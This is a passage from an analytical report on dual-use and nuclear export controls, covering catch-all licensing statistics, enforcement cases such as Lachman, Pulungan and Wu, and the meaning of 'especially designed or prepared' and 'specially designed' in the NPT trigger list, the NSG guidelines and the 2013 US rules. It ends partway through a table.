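European governments seem to use the catch-all sparingly. In 2024 the Netherlands granted five catch-all licences, worth about €7 million, and refused none, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Dutch Export Policy on Strategic Goods in 2024* (2025). The Swedish Government's report on strategic export controls in 2025 records six catch-all licences granted and two refused.

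| Country and year | Catch-all licences granted | Catch-all applications refused | Other dual-use licences granted | Other dual-use applications refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Government of the Netherlands, 2024 | 5 | 0 | 850 | 13 |
| Swedish Government, 2025 | 6 | 2 | 846 | 18 |

The two countries count licences slightly differently. The Dutch figures for other licences include 53 for transfers within the EU, while Sweden reports those transfers, and licences under its Iran and Russia sanctions, separately. Sweden refused a quarter of its eight catch-all applications and about 2 per cent of the others. One would expect a higher refusal rate when officials require a licence only after something has worried them, but eight applications are too few to establish a rate.

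Counts of refusals also leave out much of what officials do. A Swedish firm can ask the export control agency in advance whether Article 4 applies to a sale. In 2025 the agency answered 21 such enquiries. It said that no licence was necessary in eight cases and required one in the other 13. In six of those 13, it warned that it would probably refuse. An exporter who receives such a warning may drop the sale without applying, so no refusal will appear in the statistics. Three of the six warnings concerned India, and one each concerned Iran, China and Russia.

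Across the EU, authorities refused 487 dual-use exports worth €0.2 billion in 2024, according to European Commission data, but the Commission's report does not separate out the catch-all cases. It lists individual licences worth €3.2 billion for "other/non-listed items", or 9 per cent of the value of all individual licences. That is far more than the Dutch and Swedish catch-all figures would suggest.

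The category is broader than weapons-related catch-alls. In the EU's reporting guidelines, reproduced on Respectus's website, "catch-all" covers Articles 4, 5, 9 and 10 of the regulation. Article 5 concerns surveillance technology, and Articles 9 and 10 concern items that member states control for reasons of public security or human rights, including through national lists. A licence for a chip-making machine on a national list could therefore count as a licence for a non-listed item, even though the machine needs one because of its technical properties. The €3.2 billion does not measure how often officials act on a suspected weapons use.

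The United States does not routinely publish its "is informed" letters, so no comparable American figure exists. Even complete figures would be ambiguous, because few refusals might mean that exporters screen their customers well, that officials miss most dangerous sales, or that such sales are rare.

### Proving what the seller knew

If a company ships a listed machine without a licence, American regulators can impose a civil penalty without showing what the company believed about the buyer. In a catch-all case where the company received no notice, they must show that it knew about the end use. This can be hard to prove because the buyer's records are abroad and the order may have gone through distributors who did not know about the end use themselves. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the exporter acted wilfully. Intelligence that justified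 stopping a ship may be unusable in court if the agency that gathered it will not reveal its source.

In some cases the customer's name is enough to show that an export needs a licence. In 1998 IBM East Europe/Asia, a subsidiary of IBM, pleaded guilty to sending computers without a licence to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and was fined $8.5 million. The laboratory's work was publicly known, so the company could hardly argue that a nuclear end use was improbable.

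Internal messages can also prove knowledge. Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. The university ordered under an alias. According to the US Justice Department, Cadence's head of sales in China had told colleagues to use only the alias in English and write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. The company agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

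Both companies pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide how much suspicion amounts to awareness of a high probability. A seller with an unfamiliar customer and no revealing emails would be much harder to convict. The Cadence settlement also came a decade after the university went on the list and long after the tools were delivered.

Lawmakers can make prosecution easier by penalising companies that fail to report. Under Swedish law, a company must notify the export control agency if it ought to be aware, or has reason to suspect, that an unlisted item is for a use covered by the catch-all. Failing to notify is a crime, so a prosecutor need not show that the company knew. The authorities also do not have to prove what a firm knew about the end use if they have sent it an official notice.

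EU member states reported 270 infringements of dual-use export rules in 2024, up from 192 in 2023, and 144 penalties, up from 122. These European Commission figures cover every kind of violation, from paperwork errors to deliberate smuggling. They do not show how many cases depended on a suspected end use, or whether the increase came from more violations or better detection.

### Costs to exporters and undercutting

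Exporters object that a catch-all holds them responsible for customers' plans they cannot see. A company can classify a product against a parameter once, but it has to apply an end-use rule again for every customer. Governments reply that a company can ask first, as the Swedish firms did, and that officials will often clear the sale. Member states also held 154 outreach events for exporters in 2024. This reply is reasonable for a company that has noticed a problem, but it does little for one that has no reason to ask. A company that does ask may also lose the contract while it waits for an answer.

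Besides the split over suspicion, companies face different brokering rules depending on where they are. Brokers arrange sales between countries outside the EU, often without handling the goods. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, 15 of the 27 member states have extended brokering controls to unlisted items, including Italy, Spain and the Netherlands but not Germany, France or Poland. Official notices under Article 4 work the same way in every member state, but governments have to spot a sale before they can issue one, and their intelligence services and licensing offices vary greatly in size.

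Of the complaints about catch-all controls, undercutting does firms the most commercial harm. Sweden might refuse to let a company sell an unlisted pump to a suspect factory in India, only for a competitor in another country to supply the same pump. The Swedish firm then loses the order, and the factory is only briefly delayed. Firms that expect this have less reason to report their doubts about a buyer.

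The supplier groups share refusals to try to prevent one government from approving a sale that another has refused. Under a no-undercut rule, a government considering an essentially identical sale consults the government that refused the earlier one before deciding. EU law has a similar procedure, with an electronic system for looking up refusals. Britain, which applies the EU regulation to exports from Northern Ireland, can also see member states' refusals of essentially identical transactions and consult the states that issued them.

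These rules work better for listed items than for unlisted ones. Every exporter of a listed pump has to apply for a licence, so the second government will find the first government's refusal. An exporter of an unlisted pump may have no reason to apply, and can then ship without anyone checking the database. To prevent this, the second government would have to work out which of its companies make similar pumps and warn them before the buyer contacts them. The Australia Group's guidelines only encourage members to exchange information on catch-all refusals. A government can also consult another government and still approve the sale.

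Dependence on secret intelligence is another concern, because a company may lose a sale without learning why and has little chance to correct a mistake. The usual defence is that officials cannot determine a buyer's purpose from technical data, and that revealing how they learned of it would help the next buyer hide. The Iranian cases partly support that defence, because officials used intelligence to identify ordinary-looking goods. But outside experts with access to governments and samples often could not confirm the suspicion, which supports the concern.

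Governments could share more without exposing their sources. Iran Watch's *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* proposed that the UN publish a list of goods Iran had sought illicitly, including items just below the control level, which are often harder to catch. The UN Panel of Experts recommended warning manufacturers that overseas distributors might divert their products to Iran. Such warnings give honest sellers something specific to look for, but like other public notices, they also alert the buyer.

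### When a catch-all arrives in time

A case from Spain combines most of these weaknesses. A Spanish company made electrical discharge machines, which shape metal with sparks. Control lists covered the machines only if they had two or more rotating axes, and whether they did depended on the software used. The authorities refused export licences, but in April 2010 seven machines left Bilbao for an alleged front company in Turkey. The end user was a turbine-blade manufacturer in Tehran that Canada, Britain and Japan had linked to Iran's prohibited programmes. Spain told the UN in January 2013 that it had opened an investigation.

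Catch-all controls have the best record where officials learn of a particular sale while they can still stop the goods. They may learn of it because an exporter asks for advice, as in Sweden, or because intelligence identifies a cargo in transit, as in most of the UN's Iranian cases. The first route depends more on the seller's honesty. If the seller conceals the customer and no tip arrives, officials can only punish the sale afterwards, and only if someone left evidence of what they knew. A large penalty may deter other companies, but none of these records measures that effect.

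Physical goods spend days or weeks in transit, which gives other states time to intercept them. Most of the Iranian shipments had already crossed their first border when another state seized them. Authorities have no such opportunity with a file sent over a network, so a catch-all on software or technical data depends much more on the sender's willingness to ask before sending.

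## What does "especially designed or prepared" mean in nuclear export law?

Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, each party agrees not to supply two categories of items for peaceful purposes to a state without nuclear weapons unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The categories are nuclear material itself and equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

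The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". The phrase plainly covers a reactor vessel, but it is less clear whether it covers a nuclear plant's pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which are much like those in ordinary factories.

Fifteen states that had joined the treaty or expected to join met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to settle the matter. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the group became the Zangger Committee. According to the committee's *History*, the states wanted a common definition of the phrase and common conditions of supply, "on a basis of fair commercial competition". If each government had interpreted the phrase in its own way, firms in the strictest countries would have lost orders to firms in the most lenient ones.

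In 1972 the committee's members agreed on two memoranda, but they never defined the phrase in the ordinary sense. Memorandum A covers nuclear material. Memorandum B lists the kinds of plant and equipment that members will treat as especially designed or prepared, such as reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants. Exporting anything on that list triggers a requirement for safeguards, so it became known as the trigger list.

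The list names the kinds of equipment it covers, but most of its entries repeat the treaty's phrase. The IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), which contains the current text, covers pumps "especially designed or prepared for circulating the primary coolant" of a reactor. A pump manufacturer knows from this that reactor coolant pumps are on the list, but still has to work out whether its own pump is one of them.

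### The legal status of the trigger list

The trigger list is not legally binding, unlike the treaty. A history of the committee reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book*, a collection of treaty documents, describes the committee's understandings as having "no status in international law" (*NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026)). Members accepted the understandings by exchanging notes in which each government declared it would apply them through its own export laws. Most members also sent identical letters to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who circulated the list in September 1974.

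Memorandum B also leaves each government free to interpret its commitment and to control items that are not on the list. The committee now has 39 members, so most parties to the treaty have never accepted its interpretation of the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, later practice can help show what a treaty means if it reflects the parties' agreement. The practice of 39 suppliers is only partial evidence of such agreement.

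The conferences that review the treaty every five years have given the list some political support. A working paper by the Zangger Committee (2015) collects their statements. In 1975 the conference noted the suppliers' requirements without naming the Zangger Committee, and in 1985 it called for the list to keep up with technology. In 1990 a conference committee agreed to urge all states to adopt the requirements, but the conference adopted no final document. In 2000 a working group could not agree on a text that named the Zangger Committee.

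### How the list became more precise

The committee calls its amendments "clarifications" and makes them by consensus. It added heavy water plants in 1978, more detail on gas centrifuges in 1984, and more detail on reprocessing in 1985. In 1990 it added equipment for gaseous diffusion, another way to enrich uranium. It made its largest expansion of the enrichment section in 1994 and added uranium conversion in 2000.

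Coolant pumps illustrate the method. The list in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) covered only pumps for liquid metal coolant. The current entry also covers pumps for water-cooled and gas-cooled reactors, and a note describes features the pumps may have, such as elaborate seals to prevent leaks. The entry also includes pumps certified to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' nuclear Class 1 standard or an equivalent. Certification costs money and leaves paperwork, so an official can check it without guessing what the designer intended.

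Revisions that made the list more precise did not always add numbers. In 1990 the list covered a reactor's pressure tubes only if they were for operating pressures above 50 atmospheres. The current entry has no minimum, and the old figure appears only in a note that such tubes *sometimes* operate above 5 megapascals, which is about the same pressure. A manufacturer can no longer avoid the entry by rating a tube at 49 atmospheres, but exporters have lost a simple test for whether a tube is on the list.

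The committee has also removed items. In November 2025 it deleted the infrared absorption analysers used in heavy water plants because they "are not especially designed or prepared for heavy water production". An item is therefore not "especially designed or prepared" merely because a nuclear plant uses it.

For heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, the trigger list uses a purity threshold and an end-use test rather than a design test. The exporting government determines whether a shipment is for a reactor. A design test would not work well for heavy water because the same liquid can go to a reactor or a research laboratory.

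### One device on two lists

India's nuclear test in 1974 showed that a country could use technology supplied for peaceful purposes to build a nuclear explosive. Seven governments met in London the following year, and their meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published guidelines with its own trigger list, which drew on the Zangger Committee's.

Those guidelines are now Part 1 of the group's rules. The group added Part 2, on dual-use items, in 1992. Its own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), explains that a party to the treaty, evidently Iraq, had sought dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover to build trigger list items. The Zangger Committee could not cover dual-use items because, in the group's view, they cannot be especially designed or prepared for nuclear use.

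The group's history calls the trigger list "illustrative" and the dual-use list "definitive". Members decide whether an item belongs on the trigger list by applying the design test. The dual-use list contains narrow technical descriptions of items that members consider significant and controllable.

The frequency changer, also called an inverter or converter, appears on both lists. The motor in a gas centrifuge turns in step with the current, so the frequency sets its speed. At 600 hertz, the simplest such motor makes 600 turns a second. The wall of a rotor 16 centimetres across then moves at about 300 metres per second, which is roughly the lowest speed in the trigger list's description of a gas centrifuge.

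The table compares the Zangger Committee's current entry with the dual-use entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). The last row gives the group's conditions for a sale to a state without nuclear weapons.

| | Trigger list | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Especially designed or prepared" to supply a centrifuge's motor stators (the fixed coils that drive the rotor) | Usable as a motor drive |
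| Output | Multiphase, 600 hertz or more | Multiphase, 600 hertz or more |
| Frequency control | Better than 0.2% | Better than 0.2% |
| Power | 40 volt-amperes or more, from the definition of the stators | 40 volt-amperes or more |
| Parts | Entry includes parts and sub-assemblies | Entry does not mention parts |
| Main conditions | Government assurances, and safeguards on all the recipient state's nuclear activities | A licence, a statement of the end use, and an assurance against nuclear explosive or unsafeguarded use |

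The two entries set practically the same numerical thresholds, so the design wording serves to separate devices that perform equally well. A drive for a high-speed milling machine and a drive for a centrifuge could produce identical results on a test bench, but only the centrifuge drive would be subject to the stricter conditions in Part 1. The wording does not extend the control to weaker machines, so the 400-hertz inverters from the Iranian cases would fall below both entries.

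Officials therefore need evidence other than measurements, such as drawings, contracts, correspondence with the customer, or connectors that fit only one kind of motor. The size of an order can also help. According to a note in the trigger list, some centrifuge parts are not difficult to make, but a plant needs so many of them that the quantity is an important sign of the end use.

If an exporter persuades officials that its 800-hertz drive was designed for milling machines, it still needs a licence, because the drive meets the parameters in Part 2. What the drive was designed for affects only how strict the conditions are. The numerical threshold here backs up the design clause, whereas in the British order of 1992 the design clauses filled gaps left by numerical thresholds.

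The dual-use entry also covers devices whose performance depends on software. A manufacturer might sell the same inverter in two versions, with software limiting the cheaper one to 500 hertz. The exporting government must decide whether a device meets the parameters, "taking into account hardware and software constraints". Software specially designed to remove the limit has its own entries, so exporting it to someone who bought the limited version requires a licence.

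### Only, mainly or adapted for nuclear use

The trigger list leaves room for at least three readings of "especially designed or prepared".

On the narrowest reading, the phrase covers items designed only for nuclear use. In a covering letter of April 2026, the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group described Part 1 as covering items "exclusively for nuclear use". The letter is weak evidence, but the group's view that dual-use items fall outside the phrase also supports this reading. So does the trigger list's treatment of gas centrifuges, which can separate uranium isotopes and also stable isotopes for medical and industrial use. A separate note, which complements the design clause, extends the list's controls to plants that separate stable isotopes. Suppliers would hardly have needed this note if they had been sure that the phrase already covered centrifuges built for medicine.

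Almost any equipment has some other possible use. A certified reactor pump could circulate hot water in a chemical works, though at very high cost, but the list plainly includes it. The narrow reading therefore makes sense only if it concerns the purposes the designer actually had. Even then, a manufacturer could avoid the control by naming a second purpose at the start of a project.

A second reading covers items designed *mainly* for nuclear use, so a token civilian customer would not exempt an item. This fits the ordinary meaning of "especially", which is closer to "particularly" than to "solely". But it requires officials to weigh one purpose against another, and neither the treaty nor the list explains how. They could count sales, compare the item's nuclear features with its other features, or look at who paid for its development, and these methods could give different answers for the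 same item.

The third reading relies on the words "or prepared". If "prepared" adds anything to "designed", it could cover a commercial product that someone has adapted for nuclear work. The strongest objection comes from the list's entry for gaseous diffusion filters, which controls filters that are "especially designed or prepared", but the powders for making them only if they are "especially prepared". That suggests "prepared" may simply be the word for materials, which people process rather than design.

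The trigger list's entry for the powders also combines the phrase with numerical specifications. The powders include those made of nickel, or of alloys containing at least 60 per cent nickel, that are at least 99.9 per cent pure and have very uniform particles smaller than 10 micrometres. The dual-use list covers nickel powders, whatever their purpose, if they are at least 99.0 per cent pure and have a mean particle size below 10 micrometres.

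Suppose a company makes a standard 800-hertz drive for milling machines. The three readings would treat its sales differently:

| Product | Designed only for nuclear use | Designed mainly for nuclear use | Adapted for nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drive, sold unchanged to a centrifuge plant | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Standard drive with new software and connectors for centrifuge motors | Covered only if the changes leave it with no other purpose | Covered if officials judge the modified version; probably not if they judge the whole product line | Covered |
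| Drive designed for centrifuges from the start, with textile mills as a minor second market | Not covered | Covered | Covered, since "designed" applies without "prepared" |

The modified drive is the hardest case because the answer depends on what officials take the product to be. The company can point to thousands of identical housings in engineering workshops, while an official can point to the few dozen units that left the factory with different software. The treaty's wording does not settle which comparison is right. If the drive meets the parameters, the dual-use list covers all three products anyway.

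### Who decides

The exporting government decides whether a particular item meets the test. In slides for the treaty's 2026 review conference, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) credited the Zangger Committee with determining the "meaning and application" of the phrase. The committee does this by agreeing on entries and notes. It does not rule on shipments, and the suppliers' group does not vote on licence applications.

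In the United States, the classification also determines which agency handles the export. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Energy Department regulates nuclear technology and assistance, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items, according to the commission's leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. A company that reclassifies a frequency changer may therefore deal with a different regulator. In Britain, the Export Control Joint Unit and a non-proliferation unit in the energy department assess applications for trigger list items, according to the Joint Unit's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*.

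Two governments can apply the same words in good faith and reach different conclusions about the modified drive. No international body can overrule either one, so the fair competition the committee sought depends on informal consultation and on notes detailed enough to leave few doubtful cases.

### Shipping parts, or hiding a part in a larger machine

An exporter could try to avoid controls on complete devices by sending them in pieces. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) therefore include a general note that the transfer of component parts should not defeat the object of the controls. Each government is to do what it can to achieve this aim and keep looking for "a workable definition for component parts" that every supplier could use. Part 2 repeats the commitment. Decades after the first guidelines, the suppliers still have no common definition of a component.

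A South African government notice on nuclear-related dual-use goods sets its own broad test. It controls any integral part without which the listed equipment would not perform its intended function, or would not reach the performance that puts it on the list. The test would cover a frequency changer's power transistors, but read literally, it could also cover an ordinary fuse, because the device would not run without one.

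Some entries on the trigger list also cover equipment shipped in parts. The list includes complete centrifuge rotors even if the supplier delivers them only partly assembled. For reactors, it sets a functional boundary that includes the vessel, the equipment that controls the power level, and the components that hold or control the primary coolant. Exporting the whole set of major items within that boundary requires safeguards, so a supplier cannot avoid them by sending a reactor in separate crates. Governments also reserve the right to control other items within the boundary that the list does not name.

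An exporter might also try the opposite and put a listed part inside an unlisted machine. General Note 3 of Part 2 covers this case if the controlled part is the "principal element" of the machine and someone could feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose. To judge whether a part is the principal element, governments weigh its quantity, value, the technological know-how involved and any other special circumstances.

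Suppose a machine tool worth €300,000 contains a listed frequency changer worth €2,000. The machine tool is plainly the reason for the sale, so the note would probably not apply. If the same frequency changer is in a €300 fan, the buyer is probably paying for the electronics, and the exporter would need a licence. Forty inexpensive machines, each containing one good frequency changer, are harder to judge because the quantity may matter more than the value of any one unit. A further note to the frequency changer entry excludes those built into machinery or consumer goods if they can't meet the parameters once removed.

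Applying the "principal element" test requires judgement, but most of the evidence is available to the exporting government. Officials can inspect the machine, look up prices and try to remove the part, without having to discover what the designer intended.

### The missile regime's definition

The Missile Technology Control Regime, unlike the nuclear suppliers, has an agreed definition of "specially designed." Under its technical annex, the term covers an item whose development gave it unique properties that distinguish it for a predetermined purpose. Equipment counts as specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. This test is close to the narrowest reading of the nuclear phrase, and much narrower than the definition the United States wrote into its rules in 2013.

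The annex can use such a strict definition because other entries use looser terms. "Designed or modified" covers items whose development or modification made them fit for a particular application, even if they have other uses. The annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but can also handle other corrosive fluids. "Usable in" and "capable of" cover anything suitable for a particular purpose, even if nobody configured it for that.

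If the company's drives had been for missiles, the drive with new software would probably have met the "designed or modified" test but not the "specially designed" one. The standard drive could have met only the "usable in" test. The nuclear suppliers have to cover both designed and adapted equipment with one phrase from the treaty, "especially designed or prepared", so they draw the distinctions in individual entries and notes.

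## How did the United States try to settle what "specially designed" means?

The United States wrote the missile regime's definition into its rules in 1991, but only for the missile entries. "Specially designed" had no official definition elsewhere on the Commerce Department's control list until October 2013, although the phrase appeared more than 100 times in the 1988 edition.

Exporters and officials read "specially designed" in two main ways. Under the exclusive-use reading, an item is specially designed for a controlled product only if it has no other use. Under the capable-of-use reading, the item only has to work with the controlled product, so the term also covers power cables, standard switches and general-purpose chips, which work with almost everything.

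### A press that was just small enough

The leading case is *United States of America v. Walter L. Lachman* (Dyk, 2004), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England. It concerned a hot isostatic press, which applies equal pressure to a workpiece from every side and makes carbon composites dense enough for rocket parts, including parts of nuclear-capable missiles. In 1988 the control list covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches across and "specially designed" components, accessories and controls for them.

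In 1985 Fiber Materials, Inc. agreed to supply the Indian government with an 18-inch press and a control panel. In January 1987 they changed the order to a 4.9-inch press, which needed no licence. On the same day the company's president, Maurice Subilia, signed a letter promising that the panel and other subsystems would have extra capacity for a larger vessel later. The company shipped the small press and the panel in April 1988 without a licence. Three years later its engineers connected the panel to a bigger press from a Swiss manufacturer, which American law did not cover.

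The 4.9-inch press, like the 69 per cent hydrazine, was made to fall just below the control threshold. Prosecutors could not charge anyone over the press, so they charged Subilia, Walter Lachman and two companies over the panel. According to the prosecution, Subilia had told his engineers to base its design on a panel for 20-inch presses. The panel had controllers for five heating zones, while the small press had only two, and a switch could turn off the other three. The defendants disputed parts of this evidence.

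The trial judge told the jury that a special purpose need not be exclusive, and the jury convicted. The defendants then produced minutes of a 1975 CoCom meeting at which the American delegation had said that "specially designed" meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". A former Commerce official swore that he had taught the exclusive-use reading at industry seminars. In 2003 the judge threw out the convictions because he found the phrase unconstitutionally vague, although he had no doubt that the defendants had set out to exploit its imprecision.

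The First Circuit reinstated them in October 2004 and sent the case back for a ruling on a new trial. Judge Dyk found support for both readings in the dictionaries, so he turned to the purpose of the export control statute, which was to protect national security. He wrote that an exclusive-use reading would allow "easy evasion", because companies could deliberately design products with both permitted and prohibited uses. Under his reading, a device is specially designed for a controlled product if it is "intentionally created for use, and in fact capable of being used" with it. This excludes a device that could in theory be used with the product but was not created for that use.

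The ruling therefore falls between the two readings and makes the designer's intention decisive. That was workable in this case because Subilia had left evidence of intention in a letter and a switch. A company that built the same spare capacity into its panel but wrote nothing down would have been much harder to convict.

The court gave the CoCom minutes no weight because they had never been public, and the government had insisted even at trial that they stay classified. This is standard law, since citizens can't rely on a private understanding among officials. But American prosecutors had enforced a different meaning of the phrase from the one American diplomats had given their allies. When the case came back to the First Circuit in 2008, the judges in *US v. Walter Lachman* called the note of the meeting perhaps the strongest piece of evidence for the defendants.

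Judge Dyk also rejected the complaint about vagueness, reasoning that exporters of such equipment are sophisticated businesses with lawyers and could have asked the Commerce Department for a ruling on the panel. The department had asked for comments on a possible definition in 1997 but had not published one by the time of the judgment.

### Riflescopes, phase shifters and rulings after the fact

Two later cases concerned entries on the Munitions List, the State Department's separate list of weapons and military equipment. Both entries described items by their military origin instead of by measurements, though neither used the exact words "specially designed".

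In 2007 Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia by way of Saudi Arabia. He wanted to hide the destination because he believed the United States still had an arms embargo on Indonesia, which had ended in 2005. The Munitions List covered riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications". A State Department official testified that this model met the description, but he would not say what the specifications were or why the department thought the scope met them.

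Before the trial, Judge Crabb (2008) had refused to make the government explain why the scope was on the list. She compared the question to a drug dealer asking why cocaine is illegal. She later told the jury to treat the scope as a listed item, and Pulungan was sentenced to four years in prison.

The Seventh Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States of America v. Doli Syarief Pulungan* (Easterbrook, 2009). Judge Easterbrook drew the opposite conclusion from the cocaine comparison. He reasoned that just as prosecutors must prove that a substance is cocaine and not sugar, they had to prove that the scope met the description. He considered keeping an undisclosed ruling in a desk drawer until a trial a tactic of totalitarian regimes.

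The court did not need that point to decide the case. Pulungan won because the government had not shown that he knew the scopes were defence articles that needed a licence. The State Department had given the manufacturer its answer in 2003 but had not made it public, and Pulungan was not in the trade. His secrecy showed only that he meant to break an embargo that no longer existed. As an easy fix, Easterbrook suggested keeping the general description and adding the names of all the models that officials had already tested and found to be covered.

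The third case, *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (Lynch, 2013), also came from the First Circuit. Wu and Yufeng Wei ran a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and sold them in China. The parts included phase shifters, which are microchips used in military radar, electronic warfare and missile systems, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced Illegally Exporting Military Electronics Components*. The Munitions List covered components "specifically designed or modified for use with" listed military electronics, except those "in normal commercial use".

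American officials had disagreed about these chips. In 2002 the Commerce Department classified them as dual-use items on its own list, but in 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer orally that they belonged on the Munitions List. Wu and Wei shipped them in June 2006. The State Department ruled on one of the two models in December 2007, a year and a half after the shipment. It ruled on the other only in a certificate submitted to the court before trial.

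Chief Judge Lynch held that the entry was not too vague to apply to these defendants. They ran a multimillion-dollar business that sought military customers, and their suppliers' price quotations had warned that the chips might need a licence. But Lynch also held that the jury had to decide for itself whether the chips met the description when they were exported, and the trial judge had told it to accept the State Department's later rulings. The court therefore vacated the two convictions that depended on the phase shifters.

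The court upheld the convictions over another product, electronic converters, which the Commerce list covered if they were rated to work from −55 to 125 degrees Celsius. Anyone could confirm that the converters were covered by comparing the manufacturer's ordering information with that entry. For the phase shifters, a jury would have had to hear experts argue over what the designers intended and how commercial the chips had become.

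None of the three courts struck down a design clause, but their decisions show how much harder such a clause is to enforce. Prosecutors have to prove to a jury both the item's origin and that the exporter understood a category that government departments may themselves dispute.

### Why reform made the phrase more important

Four weeks after the Wu judgment of 19 March 2013, the Commerce and State Departments published rules meant to settle what "specially designed" means.

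They were part of the Export Control Reform Initiative, which began when President Obama ordered a review in August 2009. The Munitions List then covered nearly every part designed or modified for military equipment, however minor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) gave three reasons for change. It would make it easier for American forces and their allies to use each other's equipment, let officials concentrate on the more worrying sales, and give foreign manufacturers less reason to avoid American parts in order to keep their products outside American rules.

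Under the reform, the State Department kept control of the most sensitive equipment and tried to list specifically what it controlled. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) lists specific kinds of aircraft parts. The main exception is that it still covers all parts specially designed for certain stealth aircraft, including the B-2, F-22 and F-35. Other military aircraft parts moved to a new "600 series" of entries on the Commerce list.

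BIS had no inventory of all these parts and did not want to decontrol any by accident, so each new 600-series entry named some parts and then covered all others "specially designed" for the relevant equipment. (BIS calls this kind of paragraph a "catch-all", but it is unrelated to the end-use controls of Part 744.) The status of a very large number of military spare parts now depended on a phrase that was undefined and had caused trouble for decades.

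BIS also asked the public whether it could replace "specially designed" by naming each controlled component. It received only four replies, and two stressed how difficult that would be. The international regimes' lists also use the phrase extensively, and BIS could not rewrite those without the other members. It expected the work to take many years.

Some companies argued that the phrase needed no definition because its natural meaning was easy to understand, but BIS had found that companies interpreted it differently. Some applied the missile regime's narrow definition to all their products, while others applied it only to missile items. Many treated a part as specially designed if they had changed its shape even trivially for a controlled product. Others thought a modified part did not count as specially designed if it performed no better than an uncontrolled one. Two competitors selling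 much the same part could therefore face quite different amounts of licensing work, and the more cautious one lost business.

### How intent came back in

In July 2011 BIS proposed a definition that depended as little as possible on the designer's intent. One of its nine objectives was that nobody should have to "investigate and divine the intentions of the original designer". Exporters, prosecutors and juries were to rely instead on facts they could check.

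Commenters pointed out that if intent does not count, the first use of a general-purpose part can fix its status. A firm might develop a switch for any kind of vehicle and happen to sell it first to a tank manufacturer, which would make the switch a military part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), a second proposal published in June, therefore restored "some element of design intent". It excluded parts that a company had developed with a reasonable expectation of civil use or for no particular application.

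BIS received 31 comments on the new version. Most commenters thought it a significant improvement, though many still found it complicated. The sharpest criticism of the principle came in *ION Comments on "Specially Designed" Definition*, from ION Geophysical, which makes seismic equipment for the oil and gas industry. ION pointed out that an item would be specially designed if it had certain properties "as a result of 'development'". It argued that this still tested design intent, and that exporters would still have to guess what the designer had wanted.

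BIS described its definition as consistent with both the Lachman judgment and the missile regime's definition. ION also argued that this was impossible because the two conflict. Judge Dyk had rejected exclusive use as the test in Lachman, but under the missile regime's definition an item counts as specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function.

The Industrial Fasteners Institute, which represents most North American makers of bolts and rivets, was more favourable. It mainly wanted assurance that a change in a fastener's dimensions, material or coating would not make it count as a military part.

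BIS published the final definition on 16 April 2013, and it took effect on 15 October. BIS again rejected an exclusive-use definition, which it considered inadequate for national security. It did not consider the 1975 minutes a guide, because CoCom had ceased to exist in 1994. It also accepted that the change might increase the number of controlled items, mainly for firms that had been reading "specially designed" too narrowly.

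### What the definition catches

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explains that an exporter needs the definition of "specially designed" only if the entry under review contains the phrase. A converter listed by its temperature range, for example, is controlled regardless of its designers' intent. If the phrase is there, the exporter works through two paragraphs in order. Paragraph (a), the "catch", covers a broad set of items, and paragraph (b), the "release", then excludes some of them. The bureau chose this structure because it found it easier to describe what the phrase should exclude than what it should include.

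Paragraph (a)(1) can apply to any kind of product. It covers an item if development gave the item properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for meeting or surpassing the performance level, characteristic or function that the entry describes. Development means everything before serial production, from research and drawings to prototypes. The phrase "peculiarly responsible" comes from an older rule on controlled technology. It does not mean exclusively responsible, so other products may share the same properties.

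The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, an online questionnaire, illustrates the test with an entry on equipment for setting off explosives electrically. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal to a remote device, and someone could wire it to a charge, but it is not specially designed for that because its range is short and its coding is simple. A device with a longer range, coding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps does meet the test, because its properties have "a direct and proximate causal relationship" to the listed function, one that is "central or special".

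Paragraph (a)(2) applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, and catches any that are "for use in or with" a product described on either list. The narrower 2012 draft would have caught a part only if the listed product needed it to function as designed. The final wording also leaves out the reference to development. At this stage, nearly everything inside a military aircraft is caught, including the washers. BIS said it could tolerate some overreach in paragraph (a) because paragraph (b) would correct much of it.

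### The six releases

Paragraph (b) contains six exclusions, and an item that meets any one of them is not "specially designed". Several of the exclusions refer to products that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. This is the lightest tier of its list, and products in it can go to most countries without a licence. The table uses "lightly controlled" for these products.

| Release | What it takes out | What the exporter relies on |
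|---|---|---|
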